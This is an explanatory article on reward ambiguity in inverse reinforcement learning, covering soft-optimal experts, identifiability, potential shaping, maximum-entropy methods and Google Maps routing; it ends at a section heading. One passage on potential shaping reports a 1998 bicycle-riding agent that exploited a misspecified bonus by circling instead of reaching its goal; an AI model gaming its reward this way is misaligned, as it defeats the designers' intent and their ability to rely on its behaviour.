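# Reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning and what adversarial methods do about it

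## What does inverse reinforcement learning recover, and from what?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from a record of the situations it faced and the actions it took in them. The goals are represented as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action. A solution is a reward function under which the recorded behaviour makes sense as an attempt to collect as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The chief difficulty, already noted in that paper's abstract, is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal.

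### A drive home as a decision process

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a simple model of an agent making a series of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and dynamics P(s'|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. It also has a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, which makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much as the same reward now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

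A driver going home from work reaches a junction and can take the ring road or the back streets. The first stretch takes ten minutes on either route. The back streets then always take another thirty minutes. The ring road then turns out to be clear on four evenings in five, and the rest of the trip takes ten minutes. On the other one in five there is a jam, and the rest takes an hour. The reward is −1 for every ten minutes on the road and 0 once the car is home, and the discount factor γ is 0.9 per stretch.

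A policy π(a|s) is the driver's rule of behaviour, the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is a single run through the process, such as junction, ring road, jam, home. Its probability is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the dynamics' probabilities for the transitions. The value V(s) of a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward, given a policy. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the same sum for a driver who starts with action a and follows the policy from then on. At the junction:

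- Q(ring road) = −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−6)) = −2.8
- Q(back streets) = −1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −3.7

One more quantity matters a good deal for adversarial methods. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. For a driver who always takes the ring road, the junction counts 1, the clear ring road 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the jam 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Multiply each by its reward, add up, and the result is −1 − 0.72 − 1.08 = −2.8, the Q-value again. So the expected reward of a policy depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure, and two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same under every possible reward function. (Some authors multiply the whole thing by 1 − γ so that the entries sum to one.)

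The back streets have deterministic dynamics, meaning that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. The ring road has random dynamics, since the same action sometimes leads to a clear road and sometimes to a jam. The Q-values above average over these outcomes, and the ring road has the better average. But it also takes seventy minutes one evening in five, and a driver who dreads those evenings might sensibly take the back streets every night. The standard models assume that the expert judges uncertain outcomes by expected reward alone, so they can represent this driver's risk aversion only as a different reward.

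### From reward to behaviour and back

Ordinary reinforcement learning solves the forward problem. Somebody supplies the reward, and the algorithm looks for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in every state, where the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

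This works well for chess, where the reward is obvious: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. The reward a robot should receive while it scrambles an egg is much less obvious.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from observed behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes the typical data as a fixed log of states, actions and next states, without rewards. In his examples, a labour economist watches workers choose between job offers and wants to recover their utility function, and a health researcher looks at physicians' treatment decisions and wants to recover the trade-off between risk and benefit behind them.

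An easier way to use such a log is to copy the expert's behaviour. Behavioural cloning fits a classifier that takes each state as an input and treats the expert's action as the correct output. It doesn't assume that the expert was skilled or had a goal. Small errors carry the copy into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow, so the shortfall can grow with the square of the length of the task. Even a perfect copy can fail when conditions change. Suppose roadworks start on the ring road, and jams come four evenings in five instead of one in five. The copy still takes the ring road, because that is what the driver did at this junction. Someone who had the driver's reward could recompute the values and find that the ring road is now worth −1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5.5 while the back streets are still worth −3.7, so the driver should switch.

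That is the main reason for wanting the reward. It separates what the driver cares about from the facts of the road network, so that it can stay put when the facts change. (Whether a *learned* reward really does this is another matter, since many rewards would have explained the old commute equally well.)

A scientist may also want the reward as an explanation of what a person or an animal is trying to achieve. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, inverse reinforcement learning is attractive because nobody knows how to write human goals down, but human behaviour is plentiful. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe alignment as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not initially know what that reward is. They object to the classical set-up, which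 assumes that the human acts optimally in isolation. This is provably not the human's best strategy in their game, because a person who knows that the robot is learning does better by teaching it. Inferring the reward from human behaviour therefore requires an assumption about how the human produced that behaviour.

### Two models of the expert

The simplest such assumption is that the expert is exactly optimal. This is a practical problem because real logs contain many odd trips, and a single one is enough to rule out a reward function. If a reward function makes the ring road the best route, an exactly optimal driver takes it every evening, so one evening on the back streets has probability zero.

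Most current methods therefore assume the expert is soft-optimal, meaning that it maximises expected reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Such an expert is more likely to take better actions, but every action has some probability. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the bonus makes it possible to model a demonstrator's poor choices as random mistakes, which matters because humans often act suboptimally in complex tasks.

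In a single state, the soft-optimal expert picks probabilities π(a|s) that maximise the average Q-value plus the entropy −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, makes π(a|s) proportional to exp Q(s,a). The maximum itself comes out as the logarithm of the sum of those exponentials. Repeating this at every state gives the soft Bellman equations:

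$$V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

These equations differ from the ordinary Bellman equation only in using a smooth maximum instead of a hard one. When γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, they have exactly one solution, so a reward and a set of dynamics determine a single policy.

For the driver, the Q-values at the junction stay at −2.8 and −3.7, because no later state offers a choice and so there is no entropy to collect further on. Then

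- V = log(exp(−2.8) + exp(−3.7)) ≈ −2.46
- π(ring road) = exp(−2.8 + 2.46) ≈ 0.71
- π(back streets) = exp(−3.7 + 2.46) ≈ 0.29

The soft-optimal driver spends more time on the road on average than the exactly optimal driver, whose value is −2.8. Its soft value is still higher because V includes the entropy bonus.

How far the expert departs from optimal behavior depends on the temperature, which is the weight on the entropy term. These equations use a temperature of 1. The driver takes the ring road 86% of the time at temperature 0.5, but only 54% at temperature 5. As the temperature goes to zero, the driver's behavior approaches the exact optimum.

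Q(s,a) − V(s) is the soft advantage of an action. At temperature 1 it equals log π(a|s), so an observer can estimate it by counting how often the expert takes each action. Someone who watches the driver for enough evenings to learn the frequencies 0.71 and 0.29 can compute the gap between the two Q-values as log(0.71/0.29) ≈ 0.9. An exactly optimal driver would have revealed only that the gap is positive. The soft-optimal expert's mistakes are therefore informative, provided they follow this formula, with an action's probability falling exponentially as its Q-value decreases. The gap still doesn't give the reward, because each Q-value combines the immediate reward with everything that comes later.

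### The economists' version

Economists have studied the same inverse problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two literatures side by side. John Rust is one of the founders of the economic literature.

The economists' agent makes no mistakes. In every state, the agent adds to each Q-value a private shock that the observer cannot see (tonight the driver wants to pass the bakery, say) and then takes the action with the highest total, so the choices look random only to the observer. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the choice frequencies take the same exponential form as above. Kang proves that with mean-zero shocks of unit scale in this model and an entropy weight of 1 in the other, the two models have the same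 Q-values, the same policy and the same distribution over trajectories, which means that no amount of data on states and actions could distinguish them.

Rawat and Rust prefer the shocks over entropy as an explanation of human behavior, since it is unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. That seems right for commuters. But the shocks have to be independent from one period to the next, so they can't represent a driver who needs the bakery every evening for a month. Rawat and Rust concede that this restriction and the choice of distribution are due in large part to ease of computation.

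The purposes differ more than the mathematics. Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to an untried policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little, so past data cannot show directly what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Kenneth Gillingham and co-authors that estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. It found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. Like the roadworks calculation, these simulations depend on having the right reward.

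### Google Maps

The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, described by Matt Barnes and colleagues at Google in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). The states are about 200 million road segments, and the actions are turns between them. The demonstrations are routes that users drove with navigation switched on, 110 million for training and 10 million for validation. The dynamics are deterministic, since a given turn always leads to the same segment, and future rewards are not discounted. The largest reward model has 360 million parameters, most of them adjustments to single stretches of road. Training the final worldwide model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, spread over a cluster.

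Although copying routes would be simpler, Google learns a reward because each destination makes a slightly different decision process. A table of action probabilities would need a separate version for each destination, which would multiply its size by the number of states. The reward of a road segment does not depend on the destination, so Google can compute it once, store it, and use an ordinary path-search algorithm to find the best route for each request.

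The team counted a route as correct only if it exactly matched the one the user took. Google's existing method picks the fastest route after applying hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Compared with that method, the share of exact matches for cars worldwide rose from about 43% of trips to about 50%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers, where data exist only in some regions, the gain was 24.1%. The new algorithm beat the next-best inverse reinforcement learning method by well under 1%, so nearly all of the gain came from learning a large reward model.

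These results are good for route suggestions but are weaker evidence that the method recovers what drivers want, because the score measures agreement with drivers' routes and there is no true reward to compare against. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes an example from Nottingham. Google's systems had treated a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed, and sent drivers on a long detour. Drivers kept using the road, and the model learned to put a large positive reward on that segment. This improved the routes, but the reward corrects a mistake in the map and presumably doesn't reflect a liking for that stretch of road. The reward also transfers less well between regions than between destinations. Models trained on one region predicted routes less accurately in others, which Barnes's team attributes to local preferences.

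## Why do many reward functions explain the same behaviour?

Even if someone watched the driver for enough evenings to know exactly how often the driver picks each route and how often the ring road jams, many reward functions would still fit. Reward ambiguity means that several reward functions explain the same expert behaviour equally well. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it under the stated assumptions, usually up to an added constant.

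*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of its quadratic cost. How much of the reward can be recovered depends on how the expert is modelled. Exactly optimal behaviour reveals very little about the reward, while soft-optimal behaviour reveals much more but still leaves one free number for every state.

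### Rewards that make a policy optimal

The simplest reward function that explains any behaviour is zero everywhere. The agent's actions then make no difference to its reward, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The same is true of any other constant reward.

A slightly less silly reward pays 1 whenever the agent does what the expert would do and 0 otherwise. For the driver, that means 1 for turning onto the ring road and 0 for turning into the back streets. This explains the commute perfectly. But when the roadworks start, it keeps sending the driver into the jam, because it is only the old policy written down as a reward. (Cao and colleagues allow any positive payments for the expert's actions. That is a little too generous: if one state pays far more than the rest, an unpaid action that leads there can beat the expert's.)

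*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* contains an exact condition for a reward to make a given policy optimal. The simplest version assumes that the reward depends only on the state, so that R is a column of numbers with one entry per state. Let P_a be the matrix of next-state probabilities when the agent takes action a everywhere, and P_π the same matrix for the expert's policy. The derivation, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives in a few lines, starts from the value of following the policy. That value satisfies V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better next states on average, in any state. Substituting for V gives

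$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

When the dynamics and the policy are known, the condition that the policy is optimal is a set of linear inequalities in the reward function R. R = 0 satisfies all of them, whatever the policy (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

Suppose a process has three states, S, X and Y, and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. From S, action a leads to X and action b leads to Y, and the agent then stays in that state forever. The expert takes a. The value of staying in a state forever is ten times its reward, so V(X) = 10R(X) and V(Y) = 10R(Y), and a is optimal whenever R(X) ≥ R(Y). The reward at S doesn't matter, because the agent collects it whichever action it takes. Half of all conceivable state rewards therefore explain the expert's choice, including one with R(X) = 3 and R(Y) = 2.99 and another with R(X) = 3 and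 R(Y) = −500.

The rewards that satisfy such a list of inequalities form the feasible reward set. This set is a cone, because multiplying a compatible reward by a positive number or adding two compatible rewards gives another compatible reward. Some researchers study the set itself, since the expert's behaviour shows only what is true of every reward in it. In the three-state process, that is only that X is at least as good as Y.

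Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant does not change which behaviour is optimal, so the scale of the reward cannot be inferred from an exactly optimal expert. For example, drivers who care only about travel time take the same route whether they lose 1 or 50 units of reward for every ten minutes on the road.

States that the expert never visits add more ambiguity. An exactly optimal driver never enters the back streets, so the observer learns only that they are no better than the ring road. The true reward for the last stretch of the back streets is −3, but any number up to −2 would also fit, because −1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.8, which ties with the ring road. The trip through the back streets could be up to ten minutes shorter than it is, or any amount longer, and the driver's choice would still be optimal.

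Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out the general case for rewards that can depend on the action as well. Their result amounts to a recipe for building every reward that makes the same actions optimal:

1. Pick any value for each state.
2. Choose the reward for each of the expert's actions so that its Q-value equals the value of the state.
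3. Give every other action any reward that leaves its Q-value lower.

If the observer sees only trajectories, even more reward functions fit the behaviour, because any action may count as optimal in states the expert never visits. The reward in those states can be arbitrarily high, provided that entering them carries a large enough penalty.

### Why potential shaping cancels out

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. The idea came from people who gave reinforcement learning agents extra rewards to help them learn, and who kept running into problems. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a case from 1998 in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but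 did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Klassen's toy version shows why. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then give a total of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth forever can collect more reward than it would get by reaching the goal. Subtracting an additional 3 for each step back fixes this.

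Potential shaping is the general form of this remedy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted sum of the added terms is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀) and γⁿΦ(sₙ) after n steps. As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded when there are finitely many states. The added terms therefore change the return of every infinite trajectory from s₀ by exactly −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

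Every Q-value in a state s therefore falls by Φ(s), and so does the state's value, but the differences between actions don't change. Klassen adds that this holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Skalse and colleagues prove that the soft Q-values also fall by Φ(s), so a soft-optimal expert behaves exactly as before too. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

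In the three-state process, let the true reward pay 1 for a and 0 for b, with nothing afterwards in X or Y. Now shape it with Φ(Y) = 10 and Φ = 0 elsewhere:

- Action a still pays 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.
- Action b now pays 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9.
- Each step in Y now pays 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1.

A reward of −1 at every step forever is worth −10, so under the shaped reward b is worth 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0, the same as under the true reward. The value of a is also still 1, so the expert behaves the same way under both rewards.

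Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than shaping and positive rescaling can alter the optimal policy in some decision process. That result concerns changes that are safe under *all* dynamics. Someone watching one expert in one environment sees only one set of dynamics, and Cao and colleagues point out that more changes go unnoticed there.

### Moving reward among next states

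A reward r(s,a,s') can also depend on the next state s'. The agent chooses its action before it knows the next state, so only the reward's average over next states enters the Q-value. Skalse and colleagues use the name S'-redistribution for any change to the reward that preserves this average, where S' is the random next state.

The first stretch of the ring road has a reward of −1. Suppose the reward is instead −2 on evenings when the road turns out to be clear and +3 on evenings when it turns out to be jammed. The average is still 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 = −1, so both routes keep their Q-values and the driver's behaviour doesn't change, even though the driver now gets a higher reward for finding a jam. Transitions that never happen can have any reward. Under deterministic dynamics, those are the only rewards that S'-redistribution can change.

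This ambiguity disappears if the reward may depend only on the state and the action. Cao and colleagues note that this restriction loses no generality within a fixed environment, because one can always replace r(s,a,s') with its average over next states.

### What a soft-optimal expert leaves open

A soft-optimal expert makes mistakes at rates that depend on how much reward each mistake loses, which removes some of the ambiguity. In the table, the observer knows this expert's temperature.

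| Change to the reward | Exactly optimal expert | Soft-optimal expert |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a constant | Explains any behaviour | Explains only aimless behaviour |
| Multiply it by a positive number | Invisible | Changes the action probabilities |
| Potential shaping | Invisible | Invisible |
| Move it among next states | Invisible | Invisible |
| Change it in states the expert never visits | Almost unrestricted | Unrestricted, but only states out of reach go unvisited |

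The second row assumes that the observer knows the temperature. Doubling the driver's reward has exactly the same effect on the choice of route as halving the temperature, so the scale of the reward becomes ambiguous again if the observer doesn't know the temperature.

Cao and colleagues describe exactly which rewards r(s,a) remain. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function V of the state whatsoever. At temperature 1, the reward

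$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

makes π the soft-optimal policy and V its soft value function, and no other reward does both.

Solving the soft Bellman equations for the reward gives the formula. To show that every choice of V is allowed, we can compute Q(s,a) from the formula. The terms in V(s') cancel, leaving Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s). Since the action probabilities sum to one, the log of the sum of exp Q(s,a) over actions is V(s). So the chosen V solves the soft Bellman equations, and because those equations have only one solution, it is the true soft value function for that reward.

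Assuming a soft-optimal expert therefore removes the third step of the recipe for exactly optimal experts, because the action frequencies determine how much worse each action is than the others. The value of each state is still undetermined.

One choice is V = 0 everywhere. The reward is then log π(a|s), which for the driver is −0.34 for the ring road, −1.24 for the back streets, and zero afterwards. A driver with this reward cares which way to turn at the junction but not about anything that happens later, including jams. This reward fits the data exactly as well as the true one.

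In the three-state process, a soft-optimal expert takes a with probability 0.73 and b with probability 0.27. The formula gives the true reward when V(S) = 1.31 and V(X) = V(Y) = 0. Changing V(Y) to −10 gives the shaped reward, which is 9 for b and −1 per step in Y.

Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns. With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. (The three-state process has four rewards, one independent probability and three free numbers.) Ending the task after a fixed number of steps doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself. If the reward can vary over time, there is a free number for every state at every step before the last. More data from the same environment doesn't help either, but demonstrations from a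 second, sufficiently different one can reduce the free numbers to a single constant.

Skalse and colleagues prove a matching result for rewards that can also depend on the next state, showing that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. They prove the same for a Boltzmann-rational expert, which also takes better actions exponentially more often but evaluates them as if it would act optimally afterwards.

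### Too little data

All of this assumes that the observer knows the expert's policy exactly. In practice the observer has to estimate it from how often the expert takes each action in each state. Cao and colleagues show that these frequencies converge to the true policy if the expert can keep returning to every state. The observer can recover the dynamics by the same kind of counting.

The estimates can converge slowly. After 100 evenings, the driver's 71% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the gap between the two Q-values, which is really 0.9, could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.4. The problem is worse for an action that the expert happens never to take, because its observed frequency is zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

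Good experts are also slow to reveal the size of the gap. At temperature 0.1, the driver takes the back streets about once in 8,100 evenings, or 22 years. In theory this driver reveals as much as one at temperature 1, but in practice the driver looks exactly optimal, and the observer faces nearly all the ambiguity that an exactly optimal driver would leave.

More data shrinks this kind of uncertainty, but never the ambiguity from shaping or S'-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues derive their results for unlimited data and leave open how much information a dataset of a given size contains. They also assume that the expert follows the model, though they acknowledge that humans are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

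### When the ambiguity does no harm

A learner doesn't always need the true reward. Skalse and colleagues group together reward functions that would produce the same data, so a learner with unlimited data can find the right group but not the right member. The ambiguity is harmless if every member of that group leads to the same result in the intended application.

Reward ambiguity usually doesn't matter for finding an optimal policy in the original environment. Shaping and S'-redistribution both preserve the optimal policy, so maximising any reward compatible with a soft-optimal expert leads to an optimal policy. The learner can also do better than the expert. A copy of the soft-optimal driver takes the back streets on 29% of evenings, whereas an agent that maximises any of the compatible rewards takes the ring road every time. However, observing an exactly optimal driver isn't enough to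 predict a soft-optimal driver's mistakes, because the true reward and its double are both compatible with the optimal driver's behaviour but lead to different predictions.

The same analysis covers other kinds of data, such as a person's judgements about which of two short stretches of behaviour is better. Suppose the person sometimes errs, more often when the two stretches are close in total reward, following the same exponential formula as a soft-optimal expert. Unlimited comparisons then reveal the reward of every possible transition exactly, provided that they include comparisons as fine as a single step against no step. A person who never errs reveals only a ranking, which may not be enough to find an optimal policy when dynamics are random. For example, knowing that a clear road is better than the back streets, and the back streets better than a jam, doesn't determine how large a risk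 of a jam is worth taking.

### When the environment changes

Suppose action b in the three-state process now leads to X instead of Y. Under the true reward, a is still worth 1 and b is still worth 0. Under the shaped reward, b gives a reward of 9 and takes the agent to X, where it avoids the later penalties that would have offset that reward. This makes b worth 9 and a worth 1, so an agent that maximises the shaped reward takes b, the wrong action. Both rewards led to the same behaviour in the original environment, so the learner could not have discovered this problem from the expert's behaviour.

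This is consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues that shaping preserves optimal policies under any dynamics, because the theorem assumes that the shaping term is recalculated for the state the agent now reaches. Moving from S to X adds 0.9 × Φ(X) − Φ(S) = 0, so the reward for b should return to 0. But the learner has stored a reward of 9 for b, which was correct only while b led to Y. Storing a separate reward for each next state would not help, because b never led to X in the original environment, so the data don't constrain the reward for that transition.

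Cao and colleagues connect the problem to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so patterns fitted to their old behaviour are a poor guide to how they will act under a new policy. Recovering the reward is supposed to avoid this critique, but the critique still applies if the recovered reward partly reflects the old dynamics.

Random transitions allow even worse failures. The driver in the earlier example gets −2 for finding a clear road and +3 for finding a jam. When the roadworks raise jams to four evenings in five, the average reward for the first stretch rises from −1 to 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 3 = 2. The ring road is then worth 2 + 0.9 × (−5) = −2.5, which is higher than the −3.7 for the back streets, so the agent drives into the jam. Under the true reward, the ring road is worth −5.5.

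The 2 could have been any number. The rewards for "clear" and "jammed" are two unknowns. Matching the old commute gives one equation, and choosing an average reward after the roadworks gives another. These equations always have a solution when the probabilities before and after the roadworks differ. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the dynamics have changed, we can choose any average reward for each action and find a reward function that produces those averages and is compatible with the old behaviour. The change can be small, like the difference between a simulator and the real robot, although a smaller change requires more extreme rewards to have the same effect.

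The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. Restricting the reward to states and actions rules out this construction, but the rerouted action b shows that shaping can still produce a bad reward. The theorem shows only that a bad compatible reward exists. Whether a learner learns one depends on how its algorithm selects among rewards that fit the data equally well.

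## How do non-adversarial methods choose one reward?

An algorithm that returns a single reward has to choose it from all the rewards that fit the data. If the designer knows something about the expert's goals beyond what the demonstrations show, the algorithm can use that knowledge to choose. Otherwise it follows an arbitrary convention, which is harmless as long as nobody mistakes the result for a discovery about the expert.

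### The widest margin

Cao and colleagues summarise Ng and Russell's method from 2000 as a linear program that picks the reward which best separates the optimal policy from the others. Among the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, it chooses the one with the largest gap between the Q-value of the expert's action and that of the next-best action, summed over states. Doubling a reward doubles every gap, so the method also needs a cap on the size of the rewards.

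In the three-state process, where action a leads from S to X and action b leads from S to Y, the gap is 9 × (R(X) − R(Y)). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the widest margin comes from R(X) = 1 and R(Y) = −1. An expert with R(X) = 0.3 and R(Y) = 0.29 would behave the same way, and the method would still return 1 and −1. The rule does not determine R(S). With a wide margin, the expert's action stays optimal despite small errors in the reward, but the margin isn't evidence that the expert strongly preferred that action.

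Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used margins for a different purpose in *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning* (2004). They assumed the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes on the road and number of jams. Their algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every earlier policy by the widest margin, then trains a new policy on those weights. It repeats these steps until no weights give the expert much of an advantage.

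Gleave and Toyer explain why matching the driver's feature totals works without the true weights. The expected reward is the sum of each feature's expected discounted total multiplied by its weight. If a copy of the driver spends as many minutes on the road and meets as many jams as the driver does, on average, it earns the same reward however much the driver hates jams. The copy therefore performs acceptably even though the reward remains unknown. This guarantee covers only the original environment, and it fails if the driver cares about something missing from the list of features, like passing the bakery.

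### Maximum entropy

Feature matching leaves the policy ambiguous as well as the reward. Say a driver has three routes home, which always take 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and we know only that the average trip takes 28 minutes. The driver might take the 20-minute route on 60% of evenings and the 40-minute route on the rest, or the 20-minute route on 20% of evenings and the 30-minute route on the rest.

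In *Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning* (2008), Brian Ziebart and co-authors applied a general rule for such cases, which is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit. Here that means 44%, 32% and 24%. These probabilities are proportional to exp(−0.30 × t), where t is the travel time in tens of minutes, so a reward comes out along the way: −0.30 for every ten minutes. In general, with deterministic dynamics and no discounting, the probability of a trajectory τ is

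$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp R(\tau)}{Z},$$

where R(τ) is its total reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

The algorithm guesses the weights, computes the policy they imply, and compares that policy's feature totals with the expert's. It then raises the weight of any feature the expert collects more of, lowers the weight of any the expert collects less of, and repeats. Gleave and Toyer show that this is the same as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. Maximising likelihood also works when the reward is a neural network, although the entropy argument does not apply in that case.

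The justification for the entropy rule concerns prediction. If an adversary can pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the maximum-entropy distribution has the lowest expected log loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what happens. That is a good reason to use the 44%, 32% and 24% as a forecast. But the −0.30 is the driver's real distaste for driving only if the driver is soft-optimal at temperature 1 and cares about nothing but time.

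### Gambles

The trajectory formula runs into trouble when the dynamics are random. The obvious extension multiplies exp R(τ) by the probabilities of the transitions along the way. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0. The possible trajectories then have these weights:

- Sure reward: exp(1) = 2.72
- Gamble and win: 0.25 × exp(3) = 5.02
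- Gamble and lose: 0.75 × exp(0) = 0.75

The gamble's weight is 5.77 out of a total of 8.49, so the model predicts that the agent gambles 68% of the time. Yet the gamble is worth 0.75 on average, less than the sure reward.

The model weights an action by E[exp(R)], the average of the exponentials, so the best outcomes dominate. When the agent gambles, wins carry 5.02 of the total weight of 5.77, so the model predicts that a gambler wins 87% of the time instead of 25%. It treats luck as if the agent had chosen it. Gleave and Toyer describe the same error as letting the agent accept a penalty to get an unlikely outcome. With that penalty, winning counts as 3 + log 0.25 = 1.61, which is still more than the certain reward of 1.

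The error can be large in less artificial cases too. After the roadworks, when the ring road jams four evenings in five, the trajectory model predicts that the driver takes it 56% of the time, whereas the soft-optimal driver takes it 14% of the time.

In a 2010 thesis, Ziebart solved this problem by maximising causal entropy instead of the entropy of the whole trajectory. The entropy of a trajectory is the entropy of the agent's choices plus the entropy of the dynamics. The gamble contributes 0.56 of the second kind however the agent behaves, which raises its total from 0.75 to 1.31, above the sure reward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this contribution "bonus entropy". Causal entropy leaves it out by adding up only the entropy of the agent's choices, each conditional on what the agent knows at the time. The agent does not yet know how the gamble will turn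 out.

Maximising causal entropy while matching the expert's features gives the soft-optimal policy. In a single choice like this one, that policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(E[R]), the exponential of its average reward. This is exp(0.75) = 2.12 for the gamble and exp(1) = 2.72 for the sure reward, so the policy takes the gamble 44% of the time.

E[exp(R)] is never smaller than exp(E[R]), so the trajectory model always errs in favour of uncertain outcomes. An agent that follows it looks risk-seeking, although the model, unlike deliberate models of risk, was not designed to produce this behaviour. The two quantities are equal under deterministic dynamics, where each action has only one possible outcome, and *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that Ziebart's two models are then identical. The choice between them therefore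 makes no difference in an application like Google Maps.

### Does the trajectory model assume a short-sighted expert?

Cao and colleagues also criticize the trajectory model by comparing its formula with the trajectory probabilities of a soft-optimal agent. The two match step by step if π(a|s) is proportional to exp r(s,a). An agent with that policy considers only the immediate reward, so Cao and colleagues conclude that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume a myopic expert.

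The myopia appears when we fit the model to a real expert's behaviour. The 68% prediction, in which the agent seems to care too much about a future prize, started instead from the true reward.

Suppose the prize arrives one step after the choice, and a soft-optimal agent plays many times. It gambles 44% of the time and wins a quarter of those gambles. The trajectory model can reproduce that win rate only if winning and losing have the same reward, since any difference would raise the predicted odds of the outcome with the higher reward. If the sure reward stays at 1, the best fit is 0.75 for both a win and a loss, so the agent appears not to care whether it wins. If the chance of winning later improves to one in two, the gamble's true value rises to 1.5, but its value under the fitted reward stays at 0.75.

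Cao and colleagues derive the general result in an appendix, for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps and rewards that may vary over time. The fitted reward is the soft advantage plus a constant that may differ between steps. It equals the true reward only if all states at a given step have the same value, which would mean that the agent's choices had no later consequences.

The criticism is right for random dynamics but not in general. According to the appendix itself, the trajectory model is consistent with a soft-optimal agent when the dynamics are deterministic. The values of later states then cancel along the trajectory, as shaping terms do, and an expert who plans far ahead fits the formula.

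### What causal entropy leaves open

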